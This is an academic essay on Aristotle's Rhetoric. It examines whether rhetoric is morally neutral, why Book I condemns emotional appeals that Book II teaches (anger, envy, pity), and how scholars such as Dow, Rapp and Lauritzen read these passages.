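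*Nicomachean Ethics* V.1 provides a stronger reason for denying that the art could be a virtue. Aristotle says there that capacities and sciences are concerned with contraries, while settled states of character are not. Justice disposes a person to do only just things. Rhetoric enables him to argue for just or unjust ones, so it cannot be the same kind of state as justice. Garver makes the related point that a doctor can use excellent medical skill for degrading or useless experiments, but nobody could put an excellent character to such a use.

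### Where the ban belongs

Aristotle says that one *must not* persuade people of what is base. Defenders of the neutral reading, such as Hill, usually treat this ban as advice about how speakers should use arguments they have already found. "Advice" is too weak a word, but the neutral reading doesn't depend on it. Its defenders can hold that ethics forbids bad persuasion absolutely, and that politics may forbid it by law, and still deny that either prohibition is part of rhetorical skill.

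The virtue reading is more defensible if the ban on arguing for something base belongs to the education of a good speaker. Aristotle puts the ban in a list of reasons why rhetoric is useful, where he explains what his students should want the art for. This version is close to Self's claim that a wise person makes the best use of rhetoric, and it does not require the art itself to be virtuous. If the ban were part of the art, a speaker who argued for something base would no longer be practising rhetoric. That conflicts with the ability to argue both sides, and with Aristotle's admission that an unjust man can do great harm with the art.

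On the proof reading, the ban on persuading people of what is base is also a rule outside the art, but the rule against irrelevance is inside it. A speaker who gives good grounds for a disastrous policy has used rhetoric wrongly, while one who wins by distracting the jury has not used it at all. But Aristotle introduces both prohibitions with the same words, *ou gar dei* ("for one must not"). The second is his remark that one must not warp a juror by moving him to anger, envy or pity (1354a24). If the words express only an ethical rule in the ban on base persuasion, they may do so here too, and the rule against irrelevance would then also lie outside the art.

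Dow can answer that Aristotle gives different grounds for the two. The comparison with the ruler explains what is wrong with warping a juror, but Aristotle says nothing similar about base causes. The comparison would be hard to extend to them, since a speech can mislead citizens about a war while leaving their powers of judgement intact. This answer relies heavily on the comparison with the ruler. Dow would also have to explain why Aristotle goes on to teach speakers how to arouse the same emotions that he says warp a juror.

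## Why Rhetoric I.1 condemns emotional appeals and Book II teaches them

In the first chapter of the *Rhetoric*, Aristotle says that a speaker must not stir up anger, envy or pity in a juror. In Book II he gives each of these emotions its own chapter and explains who feels it, towards whom and why. He ends the chapter on envy by saying that envious judges will refuse pity to people who ask for it. How scholars explain the difference between the two books affects whether they see rhetoric as morally neutral, because the chapter in which Aristotle condemns emotional appeals also contains much of the evidence that his art has any limits.

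### The two passages

In his attack on the handbook writers (1354a11–31), Aristotle says that slander, pity, anger and similar emotions have nothing to do with the facts and only appeal to the juror. He approves of the Areopagus's ban on speaking outside the subject, because a speaker must not pervert a juror by moving him to anger, envy or pity. A speaker who did that "might as well warp a carpenter's rule before using it".

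Some summaries of this passage, including the one in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, list fear instead of envy. The Greek word is *phthonos*, envy, as shown in the text Sanders prints in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a collection on emotion and persuasion in the ancient world. The puzzle would be much the same either way, since Book II also has a chapter on fear. But envy fits what speakers were learning at the time. The *Rhetoric to Alexander*, another surviving handbook from the period, identifies anger, hatred and envy as the important hostile emotions and includes pity among the friendly ones.

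In the second chapter, Aristotle makes emotion one of the three technical means of persuasion (1356a14–17) because it changes how people judge. In the first chapter, he worries about nearly the same fact, arguing that the laws should leave jurors as little as possible to decide because friendship, hatred and self-interest often stop jurors from seeing the truth.

He then adds that present-day writers, "as we maintain", direct all their efforts towards working on the hearers' emotions. So he recalls his criticism of the handbooks just as he seems to be adopting their methods. Any explanation has to account for this back-reference, as well as for the ruler and the Areopagus.

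The first chapter also conflicts with chapters other than those on emotion. Aristotle says there that a litigant's only task is to show that something did or did not happen. Where the law has not settled whether the act was serious or trivial, just or unjust, the juror must decide for himself and not take instruction from the litigants. Yet in I.13 and I.14 Aristotle teaches litigants how to argue about these questions.

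### What the handbooks taught

None of the handbooks Aristotle attacks has survived, but the sophist Thrasymachus is known to have written a work on appeals for pity. In the *Phaedrus*, Plato jokes about Thrasymachus' skill at giving mournful speeches on old age and poverty, and at enraging a crowd and then charming it out of its rage. The Center for Hellenic Studies conjectures that teachers thought emotional appeals too important, and too risky, to leave to a speaker's instincts.

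The best-known device was to bring weeping children before the jury. In *For Polystratus*, a speech from about 410 BCE preserved among those of Lysias, the defendant's son tells the jurors that he has seen them pity such children and forgive the fathers' crimes for their sake. He points out that nobody knows how those children will turn out, but the jurors know that his own family has been loyal. Then he brings forward his old father and asks them to pity the old man instead. Demosthenes, prosecuting his rich enemy Meidias, predicts that Meidias will bring out his children and weep because he has no other defence left.

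Much of the wording was ready-made too. Near the start of a speech by Isaeus about a disputed inheritance, the speaker begs, entreats and supplicates the jurors to hear him with good will. Near the end he uses the same three verbs to ask for pity. The Center for Hellenic Studies takes this as a sign that speakers followed a template.

Some speakers were more theatrical. A character in Aristophanes' *Acharnians* asks permission to dress as wretchedly as possible before he pleads for his life. Sanders also retells Plutarch's story of Nikias, who pretended to be possessed by spirits in the middle of a speech to the assembly in the Sicilian town of Enguion. His fellow citizens were too frightened to stop him, and he escaped the town.

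A litigant could learn most of these devices before he knew the charge. Weeping children help a defendant just as much whatever the charge, and whether or not he is guilty. But according to the Center for Hellenic Studies, professional speechwriters usually tied their appeals for pity closely to the defendant's version of the facts. The son in *For Polystratus*, for example, insists that his father has done nothing wrong. So a conventionally worded appeal could still have some connection with the case.

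### Explanations that divide the text

In the early twentieth century, several scholars decided that the two chapters do not belong together. Friedrich Marx (1900) thought a different author had written one of them. Kantelhardt (1911) blamed an incompetent editor for joining them.

Jonathan Barnes (1995) holds a more recent version of this view. According to Lauritzen's *Persuading Through Pity and Fear* (2014), Barnes takes the first chapter to mean that rhetoric, so far as it is an art, studies only deduction. Barnes says that this claim would have surprised Aristotle's contemporaries, and that the next chapter would then have perplexed them because it seems to reject the claim. He suggests that the chapters are duplicates and that Aristotle wrote one to replace the other. This fits his low opinion of the treatise as a whole. *The conceptual unity of Aristotle's rhetoric* quotes him describing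 rhetoric as "a magpie" that steals pieces of other arts to build its nest.

At the end of the first chapter, after several pages about what rhetoric is and does, Aristotle says he must make "as it were a fresh start" and define it. This sentence suggests that the chapter duplicates the introduction that follows, since a reader could skip everything before it and still have a complete introduction.

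But if Aristotle wrote the second chapter to replace the first, the words "as we maintain" would refer to something he meant to discard. An editor could have added them when joining the two drafts, and Rapp, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, relies on them only on the condition that they are authentic. But Dow points to several similar links. The opening of Book III, for instance, summarizes the three means of persuasion from the second chapter and soon afterwards repeats the first chapter's demand that speakers fight with the facts. An editor who added all these links would have had to know the treatise very well and still leave its most obvious contradiction in place.

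Friedrich Solmsen (1929) argued that the contradiction arose because Aristotle wrote the first chapter while he still shared Plato's suspicion of rhetoric, and only later came to accept emotional persuasion. The chapter's hostile tone makes this explanation attractive, as does a lost early dialogue, the *Gryllus*, in which Aristotle reportedly argued that rhetoric is not an art. However, he may only have been listing arguments on both sides in that dialogue.

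The dates do not fit Solmsen's explanation very well. Scholars who look for an early core in the *Rhetoric* regularly include the first seventeen chapters of Book II, which contain the chapters on emotion. If they are right, Aristotle was already teaching about the emotions during his years in Plato's Academy. Solmsen's defenders could say that the first chapter is earlier still, but they would need evidence other than the tone they are trying to explain. The first chapter also isn't especially Platonic, since Aristotle opens it by arguing, against the *Gorgias*, that rhetoric can be an art.

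Jacques Brunschwig has suggested that Aristotle changed his mind and wanted readers to notice. Lauritzen reasonably asks why, in that case, Aristotle never says so.

If someone else wrote the first chapter, or if Aristotle gave it up, all three readings of the art lose some support. The neutral reading would no longer face its main difficulty, the exclusion of slander and weeping children, but it would also lose the passages on misuse and on the sophist's choice, which are among its best evidence. Neutralists can't keep those passages and discard the rest of the chapter. The virtue reading would lose the ban on persuading people of what is base, though it would keep the later remark that rhetoric is an offshoot of the study of character. The proof reading would be weakened most, since Dow's main argument about what *pistis* means is an analysis of that chapter's attack on the handbooks.

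### One rhetoric for good cities and another for real ones

Jürgen Sprute and Eckart Schütrumpf, both writing in 1994, accept that Aristotle wrote both chapters but think he had a different setting in mind for each. On their reading, the first chapter describes the rhetoric that suits a well-ordered city, whose laws keep speakers to the point, and the second describes the rhetoric speakers need in cities as they are. Kennedy, in a passage Lauritzen quotes, prefers this solution to the others and calls the second chapter a second introduction.

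Notsu (2002), in *Aristotle on Emotion and Persuasion*, traces the idea to Cope's nineteenth-century commentary. In the version Notsu describes, emotional appeals are a necessary evil that a speaker may use in an imperfect city for morally irreproachable ends.

This explanation can account for the remark that a litigant should only show what happened, a remark that is a serious problem for most rival explanations. Showing what happened might be enough in an ideal court, but a speaker in an ordinary one would still need the material in I.13 and I.14. Aristotle makes a similar contrast at the start of Book III (1404a), where he says that in strict justice a speaker should fight with the facts alone, but that other things matter a great deal because the hearers are corrupt. However, he is discussing delivery and style in that passage, and when he introduces emotion in I.2, he does not call it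 a concession to bad audiences.

The Areopagus is a problem for Sprute's view because it was a real court in Athens, near the courts where defendants brought out their children to win pity. Aristotle also thinks that ordinary assemblies can guard against irrelevance without any rule. So he thought some actual audiences already met the first chapter's standard. Sprute can answer that a well-ordered city need not be imaginary. But then the contrast is between courts that enforce relevance and courts that don't, which doesn't explain why emotional appeals should be acceptable only in the second kind.

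Lauritzen adds that even the best court could not confine itself to establishing facts. Aristotle says in the *Nicomachean Ethics* (V.10) that every law is general and will sometimes go wrong in a particular case and need correcting. This passage on equity shows that he understood that laws cannot provide for everything, although Kennedy thought he had too little experience of litigation to see it. Aristotle may not yet have understood this when he wrote the first chapter of the *Rhetoric*.

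Notsu's own objection is to the idea of a necessary evil. If emotional appeals corrupt judgement, Aristotle is recommending that decent speakers corrupt their jurors whenever the cause is good enough. This is hard to believe given the comparison with the ruler, since a carpenter who bends his ruler to get the length he wants has not measured anything, even if the plank fits. The back-reference is also a little strange on this view. If Aristotle now thought that the handbook writers were right about ordinary courts, we would expect him to say so here, but he only repeats that they work only on emotional appeals.

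A neutralist should still welcome the explanation, because it would mean that the art includes whatever works on a real jury, while the restrictions in the first chapter belong to good legislation. The virtue reading would hold only as a claim about the speaker, whose good purpose would have to excuse a corrupting method. Dow's proof reading would describe rhetoric at the Areopagus but not the art Aristotle teaches in most of the treatise.

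### Explanations that find a single theory

Other scholars think that Aristotle holds one view throughout. William Grimaldi (1957) proposed that *pistis* has different senses in the two chapters, so emotion can be a *pistis* in the second sense but not the first. Even if he is right, this removes only part of the conflict, because Aristotle doesn't use the word in the sentence about the ruler. He says there that one must not move a juror to anger, but in Book II he explains how to do it.

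In his 2002 commentary, Rapp argues that Aristotle blames the handbook writers for discussing little besides emotion when they should have been teaching the enthymeme, not for discussing emotion at all. On Rapp's reading, Aristotle also blames them for relying on prefabricated formulas that forced them to speak outside the subject.

The charge of neglect fits the back-reference very well, since Aristotle says there that these writers direct *all* their efforts towards emotion. But it does not explain why he compares moving a juror to anger, envy or pity with bending a ruler before using it. A textbook that neglects its main subject is a bad textbook, but the material it does include is not necessarily harmful. Aristotle thinks that moving the juror to these emotions does damage in itself, so Rapp needs the second charge, about the formulas, to explain why.

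Dow has another objection to readings on which the first chapter gives emotion a minor place in rhetoric. If everything except the *pisteis* is an accessory, emotion cannot be both an accessory in the first chapter and one of the three technical *pisteis* a few pages later.

In *A supposed contradiction about emotion-arousal in Aristotle's Rhetoric*, Dow (2007) therefore goes further than Rapp. He argues that Aristotle's target in the first chapter is set-piece devices, not emotions. These devices, such as those Thrasymachus and Gorgias taught, manipulate emotion without depending on the facts of the case. Sanders finds Dow's argument persuasive.

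Dow's proposed solution to the puzzle rests on slander, the first item in Aristotle's list. Slander is something a speaker does, not something a juror feels, so the list makes more sense as a list of devices than as a list of emotions. The title of Thrasymachus' work on pity, *Eleoi*, supports this reading. It is the plural of the ordinary word for pity, so a Greek teacher could name a set piece after the emotion it aroused.

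However, Aristotle ends the same list with "and similar emotions of the soul", and a set piece is not an emotion. His sentence about the ruler is also plainly about the state the juror ends up in. Dow can say that the set pieces bend the ruler by putting the juror into that state. But then the first chapter is about emotion, or at least about one way of producing it.

### Emotion that comes from the case

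Notsu and Lauritzen both defend this more modest claim. They think Aristotle objects to emotion that a speaker arouses by talking about things unrelated to the case, but not to emotion that arises from the case itself. Notsu adds that the second kind can help hearers recognize the truth.

Lauritzen gives the example of a man on trial for stealing a horse from Thrasymachus. The man says he thought it was Glaucon's horse, which he had promised to bring back from the port. If he can show in his speech that he is honest and has no great interest in horses, the jurors will start to trust him, and their trust is relevant to whether he meant to steal. He is not allowed to remind them that everyone dislikes Thrasymachus, or to take out his lyre and win them over with a song.

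The order of Aristotle's sentences supports this interpretation. He first approves of the Areopagus's rule against speaking outside the subject, then gives his reason, which is that one must not warp the juror. A prosecutor who kept to the details of a murder would obey this rule and could still make the jurors furious. If Aristotle thought that all anger warps a juror, he would be praising a rule that fails to prevent the harm he is worried about.

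A critic could reply that no law can forbid jurors to feel angry, so a sensible lawmaker forbids the most common way of making them angry, and the reason for the rule can be broader than the rule itself. This is a fair reply, but it doesn't explain why Book II teaches emotional appeals. The distinction between relevant and irrelevant emotion explains both passages.

Lauritzen finds a parallel in Lycurgus, an Athenian politician of Aristotle's time who had studied with Plato and Isocrates. Lycurgus prosecuted a man named Leocrates for abandoning Athens when the city was in danger. Early in his speech, he complains that most speakers make accusations about everything except the matter the jurors are voting on, and he holds up the Areopagus as the model for how courts should behave. He also warns the jurors against defendants who try to win them over with tears.

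Lycurgus then makes a highly emotional speech. He describes Leocrates sailing away, without pity for the harbours or shame before the walls he had left undefended, and looking back at the temples of the gods he had betrayed. He tells the jurors that what comes next will give them good reason for "indignation and hatred". At the end he claims to have stayed on the subject and not to have slandered the defendant's private life. He evidently saw no inconsistency between this claim and his emotional appeals, because Leocrates admitted leaving Athens and the dispute was whether he had gone out of cowardice or to trade.

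So Aristotle's contemporary Lycurgus could attack irrelevant speeches in much the same terms and still mean to use emotional appeals. This doesn't prove that Aristotle drew the line between relevant and irrelevant appeals in the same place. A prosecutor has every reason to call his own appeals relevant and his opponent's irrelevant, and Lycurgus stretches the meaning of "relevant" considerably when he tells the jurors that a vote to acquit is a vote for their country's enslavement.

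Socrates' speech in the *Apology* is better evidence on this point, because the distinction he draws there does not help him. He says he leaves his children at home because a juror's task is to judge according to the law, not to hand out justice as a favour. But as Lauritzen observes, he still appeals to the jurors' pride in Athens and tries to shame them for caring more about money than wisdom. He had been charged with corrupting the young, so the way he talked to his fellow citizens was at issue in the trial.

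The comparison with the ruler also looks different if jurors arrive with feelings of their own. Aristotle says in the first chapter that friendship and hatred often cloud their judgement, so some of his rulers are bent before anyone speaks. Rapp remarks in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that a speaker may need to deal with the jurors' emotions simply to calm hostile feelings that would stop them from following the evidence. This straightens the ruler, so it would justify Book II's chapter on calming people, but not the chapter on making them angry.

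Two difficulties remain. The first is Aristotle's remark that a litigant should only show what happened, which seems to rule out even relevant appeals to anger. Lauritzen replies that Lycurgus makes a similar remark about leaving the jurors to decide how serious the offence is, but then uses strong emotional language. This suggests that Athenians did not always take such remarks literally, but Lycurgus may have meant his and failed to follow it.

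The other comes from Book II itself. Sanders notes that in the chapter on pity (II.8) Aristotle describes how voice, gesture, dress and acting make people more pitiable. Some of this may concern the facts, because the clothes a victim wore can be evidence of what happened to him. But a pitiful voice would arouse pity in any trial, whatever the facts, so it closely resembles the devices of Thrasymachus. Notsu's and Lauritzen's distinction explains more of the text than the other proposals do, but it doesn't quite fit everything Aristotle teaches.

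### What a test of relevance means for the three readings

If Aristotle excludes only emotion that is foreign to the case, the art is still neutral between causes. Leocrates' defenders could have stirred up sympathy for an honest merchant under suspicion, which would have been as relevant as Lycurgus' indignation. The neutral reading also gives a new reason for leaving out the set pieces, since Aristotle defines rhetoric as the ability to see what could persuade *in each case*. Someone can recite a plea that would suit any case without using that ability, because it doesn't require seeing anything about this one.

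This answer is better than the ones neutralists usually give because it also covers slander that uses ready-made abuse, though not slander carefully invented for a particular opponent. It also doesn't explain Aristotle's comparison with a warped ruler, where he objects to what happens to the juror rather than to the speaker's lack of skill.

Lauritzen gives the virtue reading some support. He argues that for Aristotle emotion is part of understanding any question of value, so jurors who followed only the argument about Leocrates would understand less of what he had done. He also thinks that any interpretation of the *Rhetoric* should agree as far as possible with Aristotle's ethics. On this account, a good speech brings an audience closer to how a decent person would see the matter. But the speaker need not be decent himself, because a prosecutor who acts from pure malice can still make the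 jurors angry about something that did happen and was outrageous.

For the proof reading, an emotion's relevance to the case is necessary but not enough. Dow (2008), in *The role of emotion-arousal in Aristotle’s Rhetoric*, claims that arousing an emotion can amount to giving someone proper grounds for conviction. When a prosecutor describes a murdered man's wounds, the jurors' horror is a response to the facts, but it gives them no reason to think that the defendant held the knife. Rapp's weaker standard, that jurors should judge the question the court has put to them, could allow the description if the horror did not distract them from asking who did it. Dow has to show that an emotion can itself involve accepting a premise that supports the speaker's conclusion. Aristotle does not say in either of the first two chapters whether emotions do this, so the evidence has to come from his accounts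 of anger, pity and fear in Book II.

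## Whether Book II's methods inform the jury's judgement or distort it

Anger is the first emotion Aristotle analyses in Book II, and he uses it to explain his method for the rest. In II.1 he says that a speaker must know what state of mind angry people are in, whom they get angry with, and on what grounds. A speaker who knows only one or two of these cannot make anyone angry.

### A slap at a festival

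Aristotle defines anger in II.2 as a painful impulse towards "a conspicuous revenge for a conspicuous slight", where the slight is unjustified and directed at oneself or one's friends. To slight someone is to treat him as if he did not matter. One way of doing this is insolence (*hubris*), shaming a person simply for the pleasure of it. Hitting back is not insolence, and neither is injuring someone for profit.

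Suppose a rich young man slaps an old potter at a festival, in front of the potter's neighbours, and laughs. The potter takes him to court and wants the jurors to be angry. He can present the young man as someone who thinks himself superior, which Aristotle says is why young and rich people tend to be insolent. His grounds for anger are the laugh and the fact that the slap was unprovoked and gained the young man nothing. He must also put the jurors in the right state of mind. Aristotle says that people who are already suffering are easily angered, especially by anyone who makes light of their trouble, as when someone disregards a poor man's poverty.

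The jurors also have to see the potter as one of their own, since people get angry about slights to themselves and their friends. Aristotle does not explain in II.2 how to make jurors see him that way. Demosthenes, who prosecuted Meidias over a punch, told the jury that the blow was an offence against the whole city.

In all of this the potter keeps to the subject. In I.13 Aristotle says that a blow is an outrage only when the attacker strikes it for a purpose such as dishonouring the victim or pleasing himself. The laugh is evidence of such a purpose, so the facts that make the jurors angry also bear on the question they have to decide.

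Suppose instead that the young man only bumped into the potter in a crowd, and the potter invents the slap and the laugh. He is still speaking to the subject, because these things would be evidence of an outrage if they had happened, but he is lying. The lie may work as well as the truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Judgemental and Non-Judgemental Accounts of Aristotelian Emotions* points out that anger, as Aristotle defines it, only requires a person to believe that someone has insulted him. At the end of II.2 Aristotle tells the speaker to represent his opponents as having done the sort of thing that makes people angry, and he does not add that they must really have done it. He is more open about this in II.4, where he says that if people are not friends or enemies, "we can make them out to be so" (trans. Roberts).

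Alternatively, the potter might say little about the festival and remind the jurors that a general sneered at them last week for living on their court pay. Only this version goes outside the subject. The general's insult may be real and the jurors' anger reasonable, but they are angry with the general, and Aristotle insists that anger is always directed at a particular person. He also knew that people can take their anger out on the wrong man. In II.3 he reports that the Athenians were angrier with Ergophilus than with Callisthenes, but acquitted Ergophilus because they had condemned Callisthenes to death the day before. If condemning one man can use up the anger people feel towards another, the potter's trick might well succeed.

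The target and the grounds of anger concern the defendant and what he did, so a speaker who works on them has to talk about the case, truthfully or not. He can change the jurors' state of mind without mentioning the case at all, so state of mind is the part of Aristotle's method that a speaker can most easily use to distort a verdict. Reminding the jurors of their own poverty is a borderline example. If the young man had mocked the potter for being poor, the reminder would help them understand the insult. Otherwise it would only make them irritable.

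### Anger as a reason to convict

Dow thinks that an emotion can give a juror a reason for his verdict. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of his book *Passions and Persuasion in Aristotle's Rhetoric* reports his example. Nobody would explain a guilty verdict by saying "because I was afraid of Smith", but a juror could sensibly say that he thinks Smith guilty because he thinks him dangerous. The fear can give him a reason because it contains this view of Smith.

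Being angry with the young man similarly involves accepting that he insulted the potter without justification. The jurors can infer from this that the slap was an outrage. Dow (2014), in *Feeling Fantastic Again*, holds that an emotion's justification carries over to the conclusions people draw from it, so if the jurors have good evidence of the insult, both their anger and their conclusion are justified. *The Emotions' Impact On Audience Judgments And Decision-Making In Aristotle's Rhetoric* (2010) also points out that anger includes a judgement that the slight was unjust, and pity a judgement that the misfortune was undeserved.

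This only works if an angry juror accepts that things are as they seem to him in his anger. John Cooper, whom Dow quotes, thinks that for Aristotle an emotion can depend just on how things strike a person, even when he knows they are not that way. A juror could then be angry with the young man while knowing that the slap was an accident, and his anger would give him no reason to convict. Dow replies that Aristotle thinks adults hardly ever keep an emotion they believe to be completely baseless, unless something such as drink or sleep has disabled their reasoning.

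Aristotle's advice on calming people supports Dow here. In II.3 he says people stop being angry when they think the offender acted involuntarily, or when they decide they deserved what he did to them, so their anger responds to reasons at least some of the time. But he also says people are calmer when they are laughing or feasting, which has nothing to do with what the offender did.

The potter who invents the laugh is a difficult case for Dow's account. A juror who has good reason to trust him is justifiably angry and reaches a well-grounded but false conclusion. This description seems right, because the juror has made no mistake in reasoning. Dow also says in *Poetics on Pity and Fear of Fictions* that, for Aristotle, emotions should fit reality and not merely the person's beliefs. By that standard, the deceived juror's anger is reasonable but misplaced, and the potter is to blame.

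### Anger as a bias

In II.1 Aristotle makes emotion sound less like reasoning. He says that friendly and hostile jurors disagree about how much wrong a defendant has done, or whether he has done any, and he gives no sign that they have heard different evidence. If their feelings alone explain the disagreement, at least some of them are judging badly.

Aristotle then adds that people who are eager for something pleasant think that it will happen and that it will be good, while people who are indifferent or annoyed do not. This is wishful thinking, since wanting a good harvest is no evidence that there will be one. He puts this example alongside the one about friendly and hostile jurors without suggesting that emotion works differently in the two cases.

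Dow takes the passage as evidence that emotions do more than rouse an audience, because each one inclines people towards particular judgements. That is true, but it does not show that the emotions give people reasons, because an influence that distorts judgement can also push it in a particular direction, as a warped ruler does with measurements.

Aristotle never fully explains how emotion changes judgement, and Leighton (1982) tried to work this out in *Aristotle and the Emotions*. According to Sanders's summary of the revised article in *Pathos Phaulon*, a strong emotion can overrule reason, as when a juror acquits out of pity a man he knows to be guilty. Emotion can also lead a juror to give someone he likes the benefit of the doubt. It can affect perception, as when a tennis fan sees a favourite player's shot land in, and it can make people pay closer attention. Of these effects, only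 closer attention is likely to improve a verdict.

Leighton also thinks emotions change judgement in a second way, which is closer to Dow's account. An emotion consists partly of judgements, and these exclude the judgements that belong to certain other emotions. Someone who sees a man as an enviable success cannot also see him as a pitiable victim. This explains why one emotion drives out another, but a person can have either set of judgements for good or bad reasons.

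The same speech can both give jurors a reason and bias them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the effect of a hearer's thoughts on his emotion from the later effect of that emotion on his verdict. The potter's jurors may have excellent grounds for their anger and rightly conclude that the slap was an outrage. They may then refuse to believe an honest witness who says that somebody else struck the potter, just because they are angry. Dow's account justifies their conclusion about the outrage but not their refusal to believe the witness.

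Aristotle also does not say in II.1 whether the friendly or the hostile juror sees the case correctly. Jurors who like the young man because his father paid for a warship may need some anger before they take the slap seriously. So the passage does not refute Dow. But the example of hope suggests that Aristotle was interested in any effect of emotion that a speaker could predict, whether or not the emotion gave the audience a reason.

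### Dow on when emotional persuasion is proper

Dow (2019), in *The Persuasive Use of Emotions*, develops Aristotle's view into a general account of when it is legitimate to persuade people through their emotions. He wants to hold both that persuasion should work by giving people grounds that help justify what they come to believe and that it need not be dispassionate, though these claims seem to conflict. He thinks a rule against emotion would be wrong partly because it would give white middle-class men even more weight in public debate, at the expense of groups who speak more emotionally.

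Dow's main example is Sojourner Truth's speech at a women's convention in Akron, Ohio, in 1851. Truth said she had ploughed, reaped and chopped, and could do as much work as any man. If a woman's intellect was a pint and a man's a quart, she asked, why couldn't the woman have "her little pint full"? Dow thinks the speech invites admiration for women's work, indignation at how society treats them, and ridicule of the men who oppose them. Each emotion supplies a premise. Listeners who feel indignant, for example, accept that the treatment is unjust, and can infer that they should not oppose votes for women.

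Dow sets three conditions for this to be proper:

1. The listeners draw the conclusion because they take the premises to be true or likely.
2. The premises help to justify the conclusion.
3. The listeners actually accept the premises and do not merely imagine them, unless they can perceive for themselves that they are true.

An emotion can meet these conditions only if evidence can justify it and the person who feels it is committed to things being as the emotion presents them. A reader's pity for Anna Karenina would not qualify, because the reader knows she never existed.

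Dow rejects the view that an emotion is itself evidence, as seeing rain is evidence that it is raining, using an example from the philosopher Michael Brady. If a bull with sharp horns is charging at someone, the horns and the charge are good evidence that it is dangerous, and the person's fear adds no further evidence. In the same way, Truth's listeners do not get extra evidence of injustice by feeling indignant about it.

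Dow also considers a suggestion that he bases on Brady's work, that emotions help because they make people look for reasons. His main objection is that whether Truth had persuaded people properly would then depend on what they did after she had aroused their emotions, when it ought to depend on the grounds she gave them. He admits that this objection may not be decisive.

Dow's conditions give the right results for the potter. Anger at a real slap supports the conclusion that it was an outrage, while anger at the general supports no conclusion about the young man. But if the horns provide all the evidence, it is not obvious what the fear adds. Dow grants that a listener could follow Truth's argument without feeling anything, and that listener would have just as good a reason to support women's suffrage.

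Dow has shown that emotion can be a proper way of accepting a premise, but not that it strengthens the case for the premise. That is enough to answer the claim that all emotional persuasion is manipulation. It leaves open how often real audiences reason this way, which Dow says is an empirical question.

### Envy

Envy is harder to defend than anger. Aristotle names it in I.1 among the emotions that warp a juror, and in II.11 he calls it a bad feeling that bad people have. In the *Nicomachean Ethics* (1107a9–12) he puts it, with spite and shamelessness, among the feelings whose very names imply that they are bad, so envy, unlike anger, has no right degree.

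According to *Rhetoric* II.9, indignation is pain at someone's undeserved good fortune, and good people feel it. Envy is pain at the good fortune of people like ourselves, whether or not they deserve it. Sanders suggests that envy disregards desert because a bad person cannot tell what others deserve.

Aristotle nonetheless explains in II.10 who feels envy and towards whom. He ends the chapter, as he ends II.9, by showing how a speaker can use the emotion against an opponent who asks the jury for pity. In II.9 the speaker makes the jurors indignant and shows that the people asking for pity do not deserve it. In II.10 the speaker makes the jurors envious and shows that these people are the kind that others envy, but Aristotle does not mention what they deserve.

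Suppose a merchant asks a jury for pity because he has lost his ship. A prosecutor following II.9 might show that the merchant sank it himself to avoid repaying a loan, which is a good reason not to pity him. A prosecutor following II.10 might mention that the merchant grew up on the same street as many of the jurors and now owns three houses. This may work just as well, but it has no bearing on whether he deserved to lose the ship. In II.9, after discussing indignation, envy and pleasure at other people's misfortunes, Aristotle remarks that "all are equally useful for neutralizing an appeal to pity".

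Dow uses the end of II.10 as evidence that emotions work through inference. Envious jurors see a merchant as prosperous, so they conclude that he is not the victim of undeserved harm. Dow's *Feeling Fantastic Again* gives the example of a person justified in envying someone's undeserved prosperity, but Aristotle defines pain at undeserved prosperity as indignation. If envy does not depend on whether the merchant deserves his prosperity, the jurors' inference is very weak, because a man with three houses can still lose a ship through no fault of his own.

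Sanders argues that a speaker trained by Aristotle could not use envy to persuade an audience. If he appears envious, he will look base and lose the jurors' trust. If he openly stirs up envy while claiming not to share it, they may think him a sophist or resent being treated as envious. He could try to stir up envy secretly, but the jurors might notice. Sanders's more serious objection to this is that anyone living by Aristotle's ethics must not use unethical arguments.

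The practical objections are not very strong, since a skilful prosecutor could mention the three houses in passing and say nothing about envy. The ethical objection is stronger, but it limits the speaker rather than the art. Sanders himself says that this objection does not depend on support from within the *Rhetoric*.

Sanders therefore proposes other purposes for II.10. It could help a speaker to arouse indignation without slipping into envy, and to accuse an opponent of acting from envy. (He doubts that Aristotle meant the chapter as a defence, because Aristotle never explains how to counter envy.) These uses would be sensible, but Sanders admits that Aristotle does not suggest using envy to explain an opponent's motives. The use Aristotle does mention is blocking pity, which Sanders thinks Aristotle's speaker must avoid.

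### How much of Book II each reading can accept

The neutral reading is compatible with all of it, including the invented slap and the merchant's three houses. Aristotle's remark that good and bad feelings are equally useful is what one would expect from a neutral expert. I.1 remains a difficulty, because he says there that a speaker must not move a juror to envy. Even if he is objecting only to emotion foreign to the case, that does not help the neutral reading much, since envy is hardly ever relevant to a verdict. A neutralist does better to say that in I.1 Aristotle gives an ethical rule about using envy, which he merely explains in II.10.

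A virtuous speaker can use much of Book II, since Aristotle thinks good people feel anger, pity and indignation on the right occasions, and can also study envy to recognise it. This fits the version of the virtue reading on which a wise person makes the best use of the art, but not a version on which the art itself serves virtue. Aristotle recommends envy for its effect on the jury and does not warn the speaker against it in II.10.

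Rapp requires jurors to judge the question before them, which allows anger about the slap but excludes anger about the general. This requirement would also exclude envy whenever jurors punish a man for his success rather than for what he did.

The proof reading is compatible with most of what Aristotle says about the targets and grounds of emotions, and it fits the end of II.9 very well. It is also compatible with advice about the jurors' state of mind when that state helps them see the case, but not when it only makes them easier to provoke. It does not fit envy, however. At the end of II.11 (1388b29–30), Aristotle says he has explained how to arouse and dispel the emotions from which *pisteis* come. Dow cites this remark to show that the methods in these chapters provide proper grounds for conviction. But the remark also covers the chapter on envy, so either envy can provide such grounds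 or *pistis* here means something weaker. Dow could reply that Aristotle is loosely summing up ten chapters, one of which fits badly. He would then have to admit that Aristotle taught speakers at least one method outside the art as Dow defines it.

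## What the advice on fallacies, praise and law shows about each reading

Aristotle's advice on bad arguments, undeserved praise and awkward evidence is harder to explain as a lapse in an otherwise principled course than his chapter on envy is, because there is so much of it and he phrases most of it as instructions.

### Fallacies

In II.24, Aristotle describes nine ways to construct an apparent enthymeme. Some could hardly deceive anyone. One speaker argues that the mouse must be noble because the Mysteries, the holiest of rites, take their name from it, a pun that works only in Greek. People still use others every day. The politician Demades blamed Demosthenes' policy for all the city's troubles because war came after it. Gossips infer that a man is a rake because he dresses fashionably and roams at night, as rakes do. In a tragedy by Theodectes, Orestes reasons that a woman who kills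 her husband should die and that a son should avenge his father, so he was right to kill his mother.

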